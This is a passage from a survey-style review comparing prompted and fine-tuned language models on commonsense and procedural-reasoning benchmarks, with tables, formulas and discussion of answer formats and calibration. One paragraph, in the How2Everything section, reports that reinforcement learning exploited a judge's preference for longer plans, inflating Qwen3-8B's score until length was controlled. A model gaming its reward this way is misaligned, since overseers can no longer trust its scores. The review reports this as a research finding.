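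Expressing the gap as a share of errors also makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of options. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores zero doubles the largest model's gap on WinoGrande to 48 points and raises its gap on HellaSwag to 21. The shares stay the same because rescaling multiplies the gap and the error rate by the same factor.

This measure counts every error as one that training could fix, even though some questions may be faulty. Faulty questions would put the best achievable score below 100% and make up a larger part of a model's errors as it improves. On PIQA, replacing 100 in the formula with the human score of 94.9 changes the shares from 32%, 46% and 35% to 38%, 56% and 56%, which removes the apparent drop at 8 billion parameters.

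HellaSwag has faulty questions. Chizhov and colleagues found ungrammatical options and misleading wrong answers in the test, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). The tuned 8-billion-parameter model already matches the human majority vote of 95.6%, so it may have almost no genuine errors left to fix.

### Solved examples and written reasoning

The lack of solved examples in Sood and Savelka's prompts matters most on WinoGrande, where examples added 7.5 points to GPT-3's score. If examples helped the largest Qwen3 model as much and the smallest not at all, the gap would be 14.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 16.6 at 8 billion, and nearly all of its growth would disappear. Such a large benefit is far from certain, because examples helped Gopher less than half as much.

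An experiment on tasks other than commonsense reasoning shows how misleading a zero-shot baseline can be. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-0.5B 16 solved examples of a simple mapping, such as a word to its opposite, a country to its capital or a number to its double. Without examples, the model averaged 0.3% over six such tasks, usually because it repeated the input. It averaged 89.3% with the examples in its prompt and 87.9% after LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning therefore beat zero-shot prompting by almost 88 points but trailed few-shot prompting by 1.4 points.

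The examples helped so much in that experiment because nothing else in the prompt showed which mapping to apply. A WinoGrande prompt already makes the task clear, so examples have less to add. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Sood and Savelka's gaps as estimates of the few-shot gap.

They also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The models had already received general training in following instructions, which may have included multiple-choice questions, so their zero-shot scores don't cleanly measure what they learned from pretraining alone.

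### A comparison with mixed training data

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, also compared a small and a larger model before and after tuning, but they had the broader aim of training models to choose well among any set of listed options. They therefore trained on mixtures of tasks, including one that combined reasoning questions, long documents and sorting customer requests by intent. The models answered with an option's number both before and after training, so a change in answer format can't explain the gains.

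This mixture added an average of 1.2 points over seven tests for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.3 for Qwen3.5-4B. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the smaller model gained 38.3 points and the larger one 6.2. Li and Wagle conclude that tuning helps small models broadly and larger ones mainly on specialized tasks.

WinoGrande again showed the opposite pattern. The small model stayed at 53.6%, while the larger one rose from 66.2% to 70.2%. With the other two mixtures, the small model lost 1.0 and 3.4 points and the larger one gained 1.6 and 0.8. Two models from different generations can't establish a trend, but the direction matches Sood and Savelka's result.

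The gains on WinoGrande are much smaller than the gains of at least 14.8 points that Sood and Savelka found. The most likely reason is the difference in training. Li and Wagle trained on a mixture of many tasks for only 375 steps, while Sood and Savelka trained on WinoGrande alone. A small gap after tuning may therefore mean that the training was light, rather than that prompting had already brought out most of what the model could do.

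### Tuned models above 8 billion parameters

Sood and Savelka's WinoGrande gap can't grow indefinitely, because the tuned score is approaching 100%. In *Dual LoRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned Meta's LLaMA models with a modified form of LoRA on the combined training sets of eight tests. LLaMA 3 8B reached 89.1% on WinoGrande, almost the same as the tuned Qwen3 of that size. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 94.6%, slightly above the human score of 94.0%. The prompted model would have to score only about 70% for the gap to be 24 points at that size.

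GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with five solved examples, so fine-tuning could beat that score by at most 12.5 points. The gap therefore probably widens with size among small models and narrows again among large ones. No published experiment has tested a single model family across a wide enough range of sizes to confirm this. Xu and colleagues report only fine-tuned scores, so the gap can't be calculated from their results.

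Taking the zero-shot scores from another paper would not solve the problem. *ZO-Act* (2026), which proposes a more efficient training method, lists zero-shot scores for LLaMA 3 8B of 0.0% on WinoGrande, 2.2% on Social IQa and 12.3% on HellaSwag. Scores that far below chance almost certainly mean the evaluation program failed to find a valid answer in most of the model's output. Subtracting the WinoGrande score from Xu and colleagues' tuned score would give a meaningless gap of 89 points.

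### PerCoR

A Persian test lets us measure how much of such a gap comes from formatting. Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025), in *PERCOR*, built about 106,000 questions by cutting off passages from Persian websites after a conjunction. The model must pick the right continuation from four options. The wrong options are real endings of other passages, which the researchers selected to confuse GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A majority vote of three people was right 89% of the time.

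Choosing the right ending requires understanding sentence structure as well as everyday knowledge. One passage states that Earth can support life and that in the past Mars probably "also ...". The correct ending is "has had such a condition". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both chose an ending about Mars being dry now but having once had rivers, which is true but doesn't fit the sentence.

Alikhani and colleagues asked the models to reply with only the number of an option. They measured strict accuracy, which counts a reply only if it is exactly the right number, and post-processed accuracy, which also accepts the right number surrounded by other text. They then tuned two of the models with LoRA on 8,000 questions, about a tenth of the training set, and tested them on 10,000 others.

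| Model | Strict zero-shot | Post-processed zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Strict gap | Post-processed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 11.2 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 75.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 76.5 | 85.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

About nine tenths of LLaMA's strict gap came from the format of its replies, which usually contained the right answer along with other text. Qwen3-32B followed the instruction, so its two zero-shot scores are the same. Even without the formatting problem, both models gained seven to nine points from tuning, well outside the margin of error for 10,000 questions.

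That tuning removed 36% of LLaMA's errors and 39% of Qwen's, about half the share that fine-tuning removed for Qwen3-8B on HellaSwag, the most similar of the English tests. The difference can't be attributed to model size, because Alikhani and colleagues also used a fifth as many training questions as Sood and Savelka, trained fewer added parameters per layer, and used a different test in a different language. Comparing LLaMA with Qwen doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because they come from different families and the researchers compressed LLaMA's weights to four bits each before tuning it.

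Solved examples probably wouldn't have closed the remaining gap. Alikhani and colleagues tried them on two other models. Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 76.3% to 78.5% with one example and 78.2% with five, while GPT-4o-mini stayed close to its zero-shot score. If LLaMA had gained as much as Gemma, its gap would still have been about five points.

Both tuned models beat DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted open model in the study, which scored 82.5%, but they did not beat the best closed models. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.2% zero-shot, 5.4 points more than the tuned LLaMA, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.2%. On this test, switching to a stronger model in 2025 raised the score more than tuning a weaker one on 8,000 examples. Alikhani and colleagues did not tune o3, so it is unknown how much the same training would have improved it.

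## Ordering steps and inferring what a plan needs

One fact about the world is often enough to answer a WinoGrande or PIQA question, but a practical task also depends on the order of its steps. A cook who puts the pizza in before heating the oven can complete every step and still get a bad result. *STEPS* (Wang, Wang and Yan, 2023) tested this kind of knowledge with recipes and concluded that prompting lags well behind tuning. The size of the gap it found depends heavily on how it posed the question to the models.

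### Judging the next step of a recipe

Wang and colleagues took recipes of four to ten steps from food.com. Each question gives the start of a recipe and one later step, and the model must judge whether that step comes next. Suppose the steps are to make the dough, roll it out, add the toppings, bake, and slice. After "make the dough", the answer is yes for "roll it out" and no for the other three.

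Since most positions in a recipe have several wrong candidates and only one right one, the answer to 78.7% of the questions is no. A model that always answered no would reach 78.7% accuracy without any knowledge of cooking. Wang and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question. Sensitivity is the percentage of right next steps that the model accepts, and specificity is the percentage of wrong ones that it rejects. They combine the two in a geometric mean:

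$$G = \sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero on one of the two measures, so its $G$ is zero. Random answers give a $G$ of about 50.

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, had a sensitivity of 81.2 and a specificity of 72.8, so $G = \sqrt{81.2 \times 72.8} = 76.9$. With zero-shot prompting, OPT-30B, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, had a sensitivity of 85.8 and a specificity of 14.5, so $G = \sqrt{85.8 \times 14.5} = 35.3$. The prompt asked whether the candidate was a reasonable next step, and the experimenters compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For few-shot prompting, they added four solved examples, two with each answer, and averaged the results over six random draws.

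| Model | Right steps accepted, no examples | Wrong steps accepted, no examples | $G$, no examples | $G$, four examples | $G$, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95.4 | 94.7 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100.0 | 99.6 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 99.5 | 99.6 | 6.1 | 44.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 99.6 | 6.1 | 42.5 | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 49.1 | 39.5 | 54.5 | 48.4 | – |
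| OPT-13B | 84.9 | 79.6 | 41.6 | 52.9 | – |
| OPT-30B | 85.8 | 85.5 | 35.3 | 33.6 | – |
| BLOOM-3B | 99.5 | 98.8 | 11.1 | 22.5 | – |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 75.7 | 67.3 | 49.7 | 8.5 | – |

Most of the prompted models answered yes to nearly everything. GPT-2 Medium rejected only about 3 of the 1,000 test steps. OPT-30B accepted right and wrong steps at almost the same rate, so its answers barely depended on whether the step was right. A prompted model can favour one label for reasons unrelated to the question, and these scores mostly reflect that preference. The one clear exception, OPT-1.3B, answered yes less than half the time, but it still accepted right steps only ten percentage points more often than wrong ones.

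The solved examples shifted the models' bias toward yes or no but did little to improve their judgement. They raised GPT-2 Large's score from 6.1 to 44.5 and lowered BLOOM-7B1's from 49.7 to 8.5. The best average with examples was OPT-13B's 52.9, about three points above random answers.

For GPT-2 Large, the gap between prompting with four examples and fine-tuning is 33.6 points on this measure. The model is the same in both cases, but the prompt held 4 examples while the training set held 2.68 million. Fine-tuning ran for 6,000 updates, each on 8 segments of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 49 million tokens. That is less than one pass through the training set, but it still covers a great many recipes.

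Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, and only prompted the larger OPT and BLOOM models. Those larger models had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and such training helps later models answer plain yes-or-no questions. Few-shot prompting did lag behind fine-tuning with these models and this prompt, but that is weak evidence about better models or prompts.

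### Scoring the steps instead of asking about them

The same models did much better in a second version of the test, where they chose between the right next step and a random later one. For this version, Wang and colleagues used candidate scoring and took the per-token average over the start of the recipe and the candidate step together.

Accuracy rose with model size, from 59.3% for GPT-2 Small to 65.4% for GPT-2 XL, 69.8% for BLOOM-7B1 and 71.7% for OPT-30B, where guessing would score 50%. OPT-30B could usually tell the next step from a later one even though its yes-or-no answers were nearly useless, so much of its low score in the first version must have come from the question format.

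The two-option version includes no tuned model, so there is no gap to calculate. A rough substitute for a tuned score is the average of the tuned GPT-2 Small's sensitivity and specificity, which is 77.0% and also has a chance level of 50%. That is about 5 points above the prompted OPT-30B's two-option score, whereas GPT-2 Small leads by 42 points on $G$. The comparison is loose because the two versions sample wrong steps differently, but any lead is notable for a model with less than a two-hundredth of the parameters.

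Some of the steps counted as wrong in this test would do no harm. If a recipe calls for chopped onions and chopped potatoes, the cook can start with either, but only the order on the website counts as correct. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, also used food.com, but had a language model pick out the recipes that need a strict order, which left only 1,740 of 5,000. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter. They suggest that 70% to 80% may be the highest score pretrained models can reach because their commonsense knowledge is only implicit in their weights, but interchangeable steps would also limit scores.

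### Warnings and tips

Knowing how to do something includes knowing what can go wrong. *PARADISE* (Uzunoğlu, Safa and Şahin, 2024) tests this with goals from wikiHow and the warnings and tips that accompany them. For example, a guide to removing ink stains from fabric warns readers to blot and never rub. The model gets the goal and four warnings, or four tips, and has to pick the one that belongs to that goal. Without the steps, it has to infer that someone cleaning a stain will be tempted to rub.

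The wrong options are warnings and tips from other guides, chosen because their nouns and verbs are close in meaning to those in the right answer. Experts checked the 500 test questions for each task and removed any with more than one good answer. The training sets, with 33,000 questions on warnings and 71,000 on tips, were not checked.

| Model | Method | Warnings | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | fine-tuned | 90.7 | 93.7 |
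| DistilBERT | fine-tuned | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | zero-shot | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| PaLM 2 | zero-shot | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | zero-shot | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | zero-shot | 65.2 | 64.5 |
| People | – | 94.0 | 96.0 |

DeBERTa beat GPT-4 by 4.5 points on warnings and 4.9 on tips. With 500 questions per task, both leads are slightly larger than sampling error would explain. The human scores come from two students who answered 100 questions, so the gap between DeBERTa and human performance is uncertain. Even DistilBERT, the weakest of the four fine-tuned models, beat every open prompted model by at least ten points.

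Uzunoğlu and colleagues then checked how much the models relied on matching words. If the goal is about cats and only one option mentions cats, a model can answer by matching that word. They deleted words that the goal shared with only one of the options, about two tokens from options that averaged forty. The tuned models lost 15% to 20% of their accuracy and the prompted ones lost 5% to 15%. DeBERTa lost the least of the tuned models, but a 15-point drop would put it at about 76% on warnings, below GPT-4 if GPT-4 lost less than 10 points.

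Tuning had evidently taught the models to make good use of shared words, which probably explains part of their lead. This was at least partly legitimate, since a warning about cats is more likely to belong to a guide about cats. Deleting the word also makes the sentence harder to understand, and the tuned models had never trained on sentences with words missing.

Fine-tuned DeBERTa and prompted GPT-4 tended to fail on different questions. Among the questions only one model got wrong, DeBERTa's errors were more often about physical matters such as sports, pets and gardening, and GPT-4's were more often about computers, relationships and youth. If tuning simply added knowledge to what a prompted model already has, GPT-4 should also have missed most of the questions DeBERTa missed. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the pattern can't be attributed to tuning alone.

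A fine-tuned model can also score well on a task while often getting the effects of the steps wrong. *Transferring Procedural Knowledge across Commonsense Tasks* (Jiang, Ilievski and Ma, 2023) trained a model on pairs of short stories about everyday actions, one of which describes something impossible, such as writing in a notebook that is somewhere else. The model picked the plausible story 97.3% of the time and found the two conflicting sentences in 78.4% of cases. It got the story, the sentences and the physical states of the objects all correct in only 27.6%, although its training had covered all three. On PIQA, which it had not trained on, it scored 59.0%, against 79.2% for a model tuned on PIQA.

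### Writing a plan from a few examples

Prompting has done better when the task is to write a plan. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used proScript, a collection of everyday goals with human-written scripts. Each script is a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges show which steps must come before others. To serve potpies, for example, one can take the pies out to cool and open the cabinet in either order, but must do both before taking out the plates.

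Graphs are awkward for language models to write because little of their pretraining text looks like a list of nodes and edges. Madaan and colleagues turned each script into a short Python program, with one object per step and a line of code for each dependency. They prompted Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, with 15 of these programs and the first lines of a new one, which stated only the goal, and Codex completed the program. They compared this approach with the largest T5, fine-tuned on all of the roughly 3,500 scripts, and with a GPT-3 model given 15 examples with the graphs written as text.

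| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Graph edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 23.80 | 35.50 | 1.89 |
| Codex, 15 examples as code | 25.24 | 38.28 | 2.10 |
| GPT-3, 15 examples as text | 23.11 | 36.51 | 1.44 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much of the wording matches a human-written script, so higher is better. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the model's graph into the reference graph, so lower is better. Codex scored slightly better than T5 on wording and slightly worse on structure. GPT-3 had the best structure score of the three. On a related task, Codex tracked where water, light and carbon dioxide are at each stage of processes such as photosynthesis. With only three examples in its prompt, it reached an F1 score of 63.0, less than ten points behind the best system trained on the full data.

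Word overlap with a single reference is a poor measure of whether a plan works, because a good plan can use quite different words. Human ratings are more informative. *PLASMA* (Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of plans for 250 proScript goals. On a scale of one to five for overall quality, human-written plans averaged 4.57, Codex with 16 examples averaged 4.55, and GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and 5 examples averaged 4.90.

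The researchers wanted to make small models plan well. They prompted Curie, a weaker version of GPT-3, to write plans, removed the bad ones with a classifier trained on human judgements, and kept 57,794. They then tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these plans and on related planning data, some of it written by a stronger GPT-3. The tuned model scored 4.28, or 4.58 when a separately trained verifier helped choose each step. Curie scored 3.75 when prompted with five examples. So a tuned model can outperform the prompted model that wrote much of its training data, at least when the mistakes are filtered out. The tuned model still scored lower than the largest prompted model.

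Tuning had a clear advantage where a plan had to fit an unusual format. VirtualHome, a simulated household, accepts only 42 kinds of action. Brahman and colleagues tuned their model further on about 4,000 human-labelled plans for it, and human judges found 43.7% of the model's plans for 88 test goals correct. An earlier system that prompted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with one example got 18.3%, even with extra components to make its steps executable. The 4,000 plans alone can't explain the difference, because a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 tuned on the same data did worse than the prompted system. Brahman and colleagues had already trained their model on tens of thousands of general plans, which may have mattered more.

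### Putting given steps in order

Writing a plan lets a model choose steps whose order it knows. In a second task, Madaan and colleagues gave the models the steps of a script in random order and asked only for the edges between them. If $E$ is the set of edges in the reference and $\hat{E}$ the model's set, precision $p$, recall $r$ and the combined score are

$$p = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|}, \qquad r = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

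Codex, prompted with 15 examples, reached an F1 of 56.2 at ordering steps. T5 reached 51.9 after fine-tuning on 100 scripts, 60.2 after 1,000 and 75.7 after the full set of about 4,000. Prompting was better than fine-tuning on 100 scripts but 19.5 points worse than fine-tuning on all the data. Codex's advantage on whole scripts therefore came from writing suitable steps rather than from ordering them.

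More examples in the prompt don't seem to fix this. Anika and Miah tested five models on recipes with six to eight shuffled steps, giving them zero, three or five solved examples. The scores below are the percentage of steps the models put in exactly the right position.

| Model | No examples | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 45 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59 | 62 | 61 |
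| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | 71 | 63 | 62 |

Three examples raised Llama's score by 12 points and the scores of the other models without written reasoning by one to three points. Adding two more examples didn't help any of them. Qwen3 got worse. The study tested no fine-tuned models, so it can't show how these mostly small gains compare with what fine-tuning would have added.

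Exact position is a hard standard. If a model moves the first step of a seven-step recipe to the end and leaves the rest alone, every step is in the wrong place, though 15 of the 21 pairs of steps are still in the right order. Kendall's tau gives credit for this. With $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order among $n$ steps,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

With three examples, Llama's tau was 0.83, so it put more than 90% of the pairs of steps in the right order, but it placed only 45% of the steps correctly.

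*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these ordering tests, goes well beyond recipes, with subjects from cakes to garden pests. It gave 12 models a set of tasks about 6,885 wikiHow procedures, without solved examples. Reordering shuffled steps was one of the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at it, recovered the exact order for 63.0% of all procedures, 86.8% of those with two steps and 33.1% of those with nine or more.

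The fall with length looks steep, but a simple calculation reproduces it. Suppose the model gets each link between one step and the next right with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. A procedure with $n$ steps has $n-1$ links, so

$$P(\text{exact order}) = q^{\,n-1}.$$

Two-step procedures give $q = 0.868$. The formula then predicts 65% for four steps, the median length in the test, and 32% for nine. The actual scores are close, at 63.0% overall and 33.1% for the longest group. Long procedures may therefore be harder only because they have more links to get wrong.

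Some of the errors also come from the evaluation. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a different order can be valid when two steps are interchangeable, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for it. The references can also be wrong. When human annotators checked a sample of 200 reference procedures, a majority judged only 81.5% correct, meaning that they kept the necessary steps, left out the rest and had a logical order. A model can't be expected to match a faulty reference. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it wrote whole plans, 92.1% of which passed an automatic judge that checked for serious failures instead of one fixed order. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a test sample, so the 92.1% is approximate too.

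Larger models were moderately better at ordering steps. Among Qwen3 models prompted to answer without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 38.0% at 4 billion parameters to 39.8% at 8 billion, 45.3% at 14 billion and 48.6% at 32 billion. Nobody has published a model tuned on these tasks, so the share of the remaining errors that training could remove is unknown. T5's 19.5-point lead on proScript suggests that share could be large for smaller models, but that comparison is four years old.

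### What training adds to written plans

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained recent models on procedures. They collected 351,000 how-to procedures from the web and set aside 7,000 for testing. The model receives a goal, a list of materials and the number of steps to write. An automatic judge checks for any failure that would stop the plan from working. One plan for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment failed because it left out the 30 days in which the other owners may buy the share first.

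Every model had the same three solved examples in its prompt before and after training, so the difference isolates the effect of training. Chang and colleagues tried two training methods on 100,000 procedures. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the plan on the web page. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several plans for each goal, and training raises the probability of those the judge scored higher.

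| Model | Change from fine-tuning | Change from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained only | +1.1 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained only | −0.3 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained only | +1.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | −1.2 | +13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | −2.9 | +10.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction-tuned | −8.2 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | – | +10.6 |

On this test, the gap as usually defined was close to zero or negative, because a few examples in the prompt did as well as training on 100,000 more. Chang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate one particular text for each goal, while the test accepts any plan that works. On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, the model is trained and scored on the same task, choosing the right option.

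Part of the largest loss may come from the judge, which tends to pass longer plans more often. Fine-tuning shortened the instruction-tuned Olmo's plans from about 102 tokens to 74. Chang and colleagues measured how strongly plan length was associated with passing for that model. If the association were causal, the shortening alone would lower its score from 30.2% to about 24%, which is most of the drop to its actual score of 22.1%.

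Reinforcement learning could have exploited the same weakness. When Chang and colleagues left length uncontrolled, Qwen3-8B's plans grew to 1.5 times the reference length and its score rose to 67.0%. In the main experiment, they rewarded plans for staying near the reference length, and the score rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Most of that gain remained under other judges, at 8.8 points with GPT-5 and 8.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompted frontier models still scored much higher, with GPT-5 at 68.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 64.3%.

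The models don't appear to have improved mainly by learning new facts about each subject. Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points after training only on science and technology procedures, almost as much as the 10.1 it gained from all 14 topics, and its plans for health and travel improved too. Training on cooking alone added 5.6 points. The gains also depended heavily on what a model had learned beforehand. When Chang and colleagues applied fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining, the reinforcement learning stage added 3.6 points to a version one tenth of the way through and 20.3 to the finished one.

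## How the answer is read off the model

A prompted model may work out the right answer but still be marked wrong, because it wasn't trained to use the required answer format and has to infer it from an instruction or a few examples. Fine-tuning teaches the format easily. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, note that a T5 model tuned on question answering writes out one of the listed options 99.4% of the time on OpenBookQA, a science test. If format were the whole explanation for the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, a better way of reading off the answer would close it without any training.

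### A preference for one label

A prompt might contain a bad film review labelled "Negative", a good one labelled "Positive", and a third review for the model to label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) replaced the third review in such a prompt with "N/A", which is neither praise nor criticism. An unbiased model would give each label a 50% probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

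GPT-3 tended to predict labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, as well as words that are common in pretraining text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the version with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Changing only the order of two examples lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

Such a model may still rank the reviews well. With one prompt that made GPT-3 lean towards "Positive", Zhao and colleagues found that it would have been right 94% of the time if it had needed a probability of 68% instead of 50% to choose that label. Finding the best cut-off this way takes labelled data, so they proposed estimating the bias from the "N/A" prompt. They call this contextual calibration. If $\hat{p}$ is the vector of label probabilities for the real input and $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ the vector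 for the content-free input, the corrected scores are

$$\hat{q} = \operatorname{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \operatorname{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0.$$

The softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the method amounts to dividing each label's probability by its "N/A" probability and picking the largest result. Say GPT-3 gives a new review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative" (invented figures). The corrected scores are $0.58/0.618 = 0.94$ for "Positive" and $0.42/0.382 = 1.10$ for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative".

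Calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's zero-shot accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on a test of sorting news articles into four topics. With eight examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy by only 5.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues didn't try calibration on a commonsense test. In STEPS, most prompted models accepted nearly every recipe step, which looks like the same problem. Calibration would help there only if the models gave "yes" a higher probability for right steps than for wrong ones, and we can't tell from their final answers whether they did. Most commonsense tests also have different options for every question, so they have no fixed set of labels to correct. The nearest equivalent is the PMI score, which corrects each option separately.

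### Probability split among wordings

Holtzman and colleagues designed the PMI score for cases like the "whirlpool bath" question, where a more common wording takes probability from the right option. They compared it with two other scoring formulas on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, giving the model no solved examples. Besides CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, the table includes COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story.

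| Test | Summed log-probability | Divided by number of tokens | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| StoryCloze | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On CommonsenseQA, the correction raised the larger model's score by 5.7 points compared with using the raw sum, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version's by 11.5 points. UNICORN scored 79.3% on that test after fine-tuning, so the correction closed roughly a third of the gap between it and the larger model.

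On HellaSwag, PMI did worst, while dividing by length added almost 20 points. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong endings fit the topic but are odd in themselves. If so, how natural an ending sounds on its own is a useful clue, and PMI removes it.

Reversing the COPA questions tests whether competing wordings lower the raw score. The original might ask whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the experimenter compares how probable each makes the same ending, "the bar closed". With only one ending to score, wordings can't compete, so the raw score should rise if competition had been holding it down. It rose from 69.0% to 73.0% for GPT-2 with 1.6 billion parameters, but fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. The reversed sentences may read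 less naturally, which could hide a benefit, but the result gives little support to competing wordings as the explanation for large models.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit how much damage competition can do. Let $M$ be the total probability that the model gives to the listed options, $\hat{y}$ the option it finds most probable, and $y_2$ the runner-up. Other wordings share at most $1 - M$, so they can't have changed the answer if

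$$1 - M < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x).$$

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, adding it to "puddle" would give only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

When the prompt listed the options with letters and included one solved example, $M$ was close to 100% for all six models tested. This practically eliminated competition between wordings, but accuracy often did not improve. On CommonsenseQA, prompts that gave a higher $M$ tended to give lower accuracy for four of the models, including OPT-30B and two versions of GPT-3 without instruction training. Only the two strongest instruction-tuned models did better as $M$ rose. The older models evidently lost more accuracy from having the options listed than they gained, if anything, from removing competing wordings.

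### Tying an option to its letter

Part of that trouble comes from symbol binding, the step of connecting a chosen option with its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats choosing and binding as two stages of computation. The link between an option and its letter exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it during pretraining.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) give an example of the second stage failing. They asked GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it answered A. When they put French beans first and pizza last, it answered A again, which now meant French beans.

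A strong preference for the letter A would produce the same result. Calibration could fix that if the right option still made its letter somewhat more probable, but not if the model had failed to connect the options with their letters at all.

Consistency is how often a model gives its most frequent answer when a question is repeated with its options in every possible order, which is 24 orders for four options. A model that always picks whichever option is labeled A scores 25%, and GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored about twice as high as the original GPT-3.

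Accuracy followed the same pattern. With five examples on OpenBookQA, GPT-3's accuracy fell 16 points, from 57.4% with the best form of candidate scoring to 41.4% with letters. Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code, gained 17 points from the same change, rising from 65.6% to 83.0%.

Robinson and colleagues then tested Codex on the commonsense benchmarks, with as many solved examples as its prompt could hold. They compared it with the best fine-tuned models of the time, mostly UNICORN. For candidate scoring, they used the formula that did best on the test questions, which slightly inflates that method's results.

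| Test | Candidate scoring | Letters | Letters, hidden test questions | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 62.4 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.6 | 83.2 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 86.1 | 84.5 | – | 90.1 |
| WinoGrande | 75.5 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | – | 73.6 | – | 93.9 |

Where Codex has a score on the hidden test questions, the fine-tuned scores are also for those questions. When it answered with letters, Codex came within 2.5 points of the record on CommonsenseQA and within 7.2 on Social IQa. Gopher, which chose by candidate scoring, trailed UNICORN by 25.7 points on Social IQa. Codex gained 12.5 points on Social IQa by switching to letters, so a large part of Gopher's deficit probably came from candidate scoring.

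Social IQa may benefit so much because its options are easier to judge side by side. Two reactions to a story might both be plausible but one better, and candidate scoring never shows the model both together. Borchmann (2025) makes the same argument about newer models, and reports that letting them compare the options directly reduces the gaps dramatically on Social IQa and gives better-than-human results on OpenBookQA.

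On WinoGrande, Codex scored 3.4 points lower when it answered with a letter than with candidate scoring. Robinson and colleagues point out that the options are short, often a single word, so differences in length and wording distort candidate scoring less. With either method, Codex trailed the best fine-tuned score by more than 15 points.

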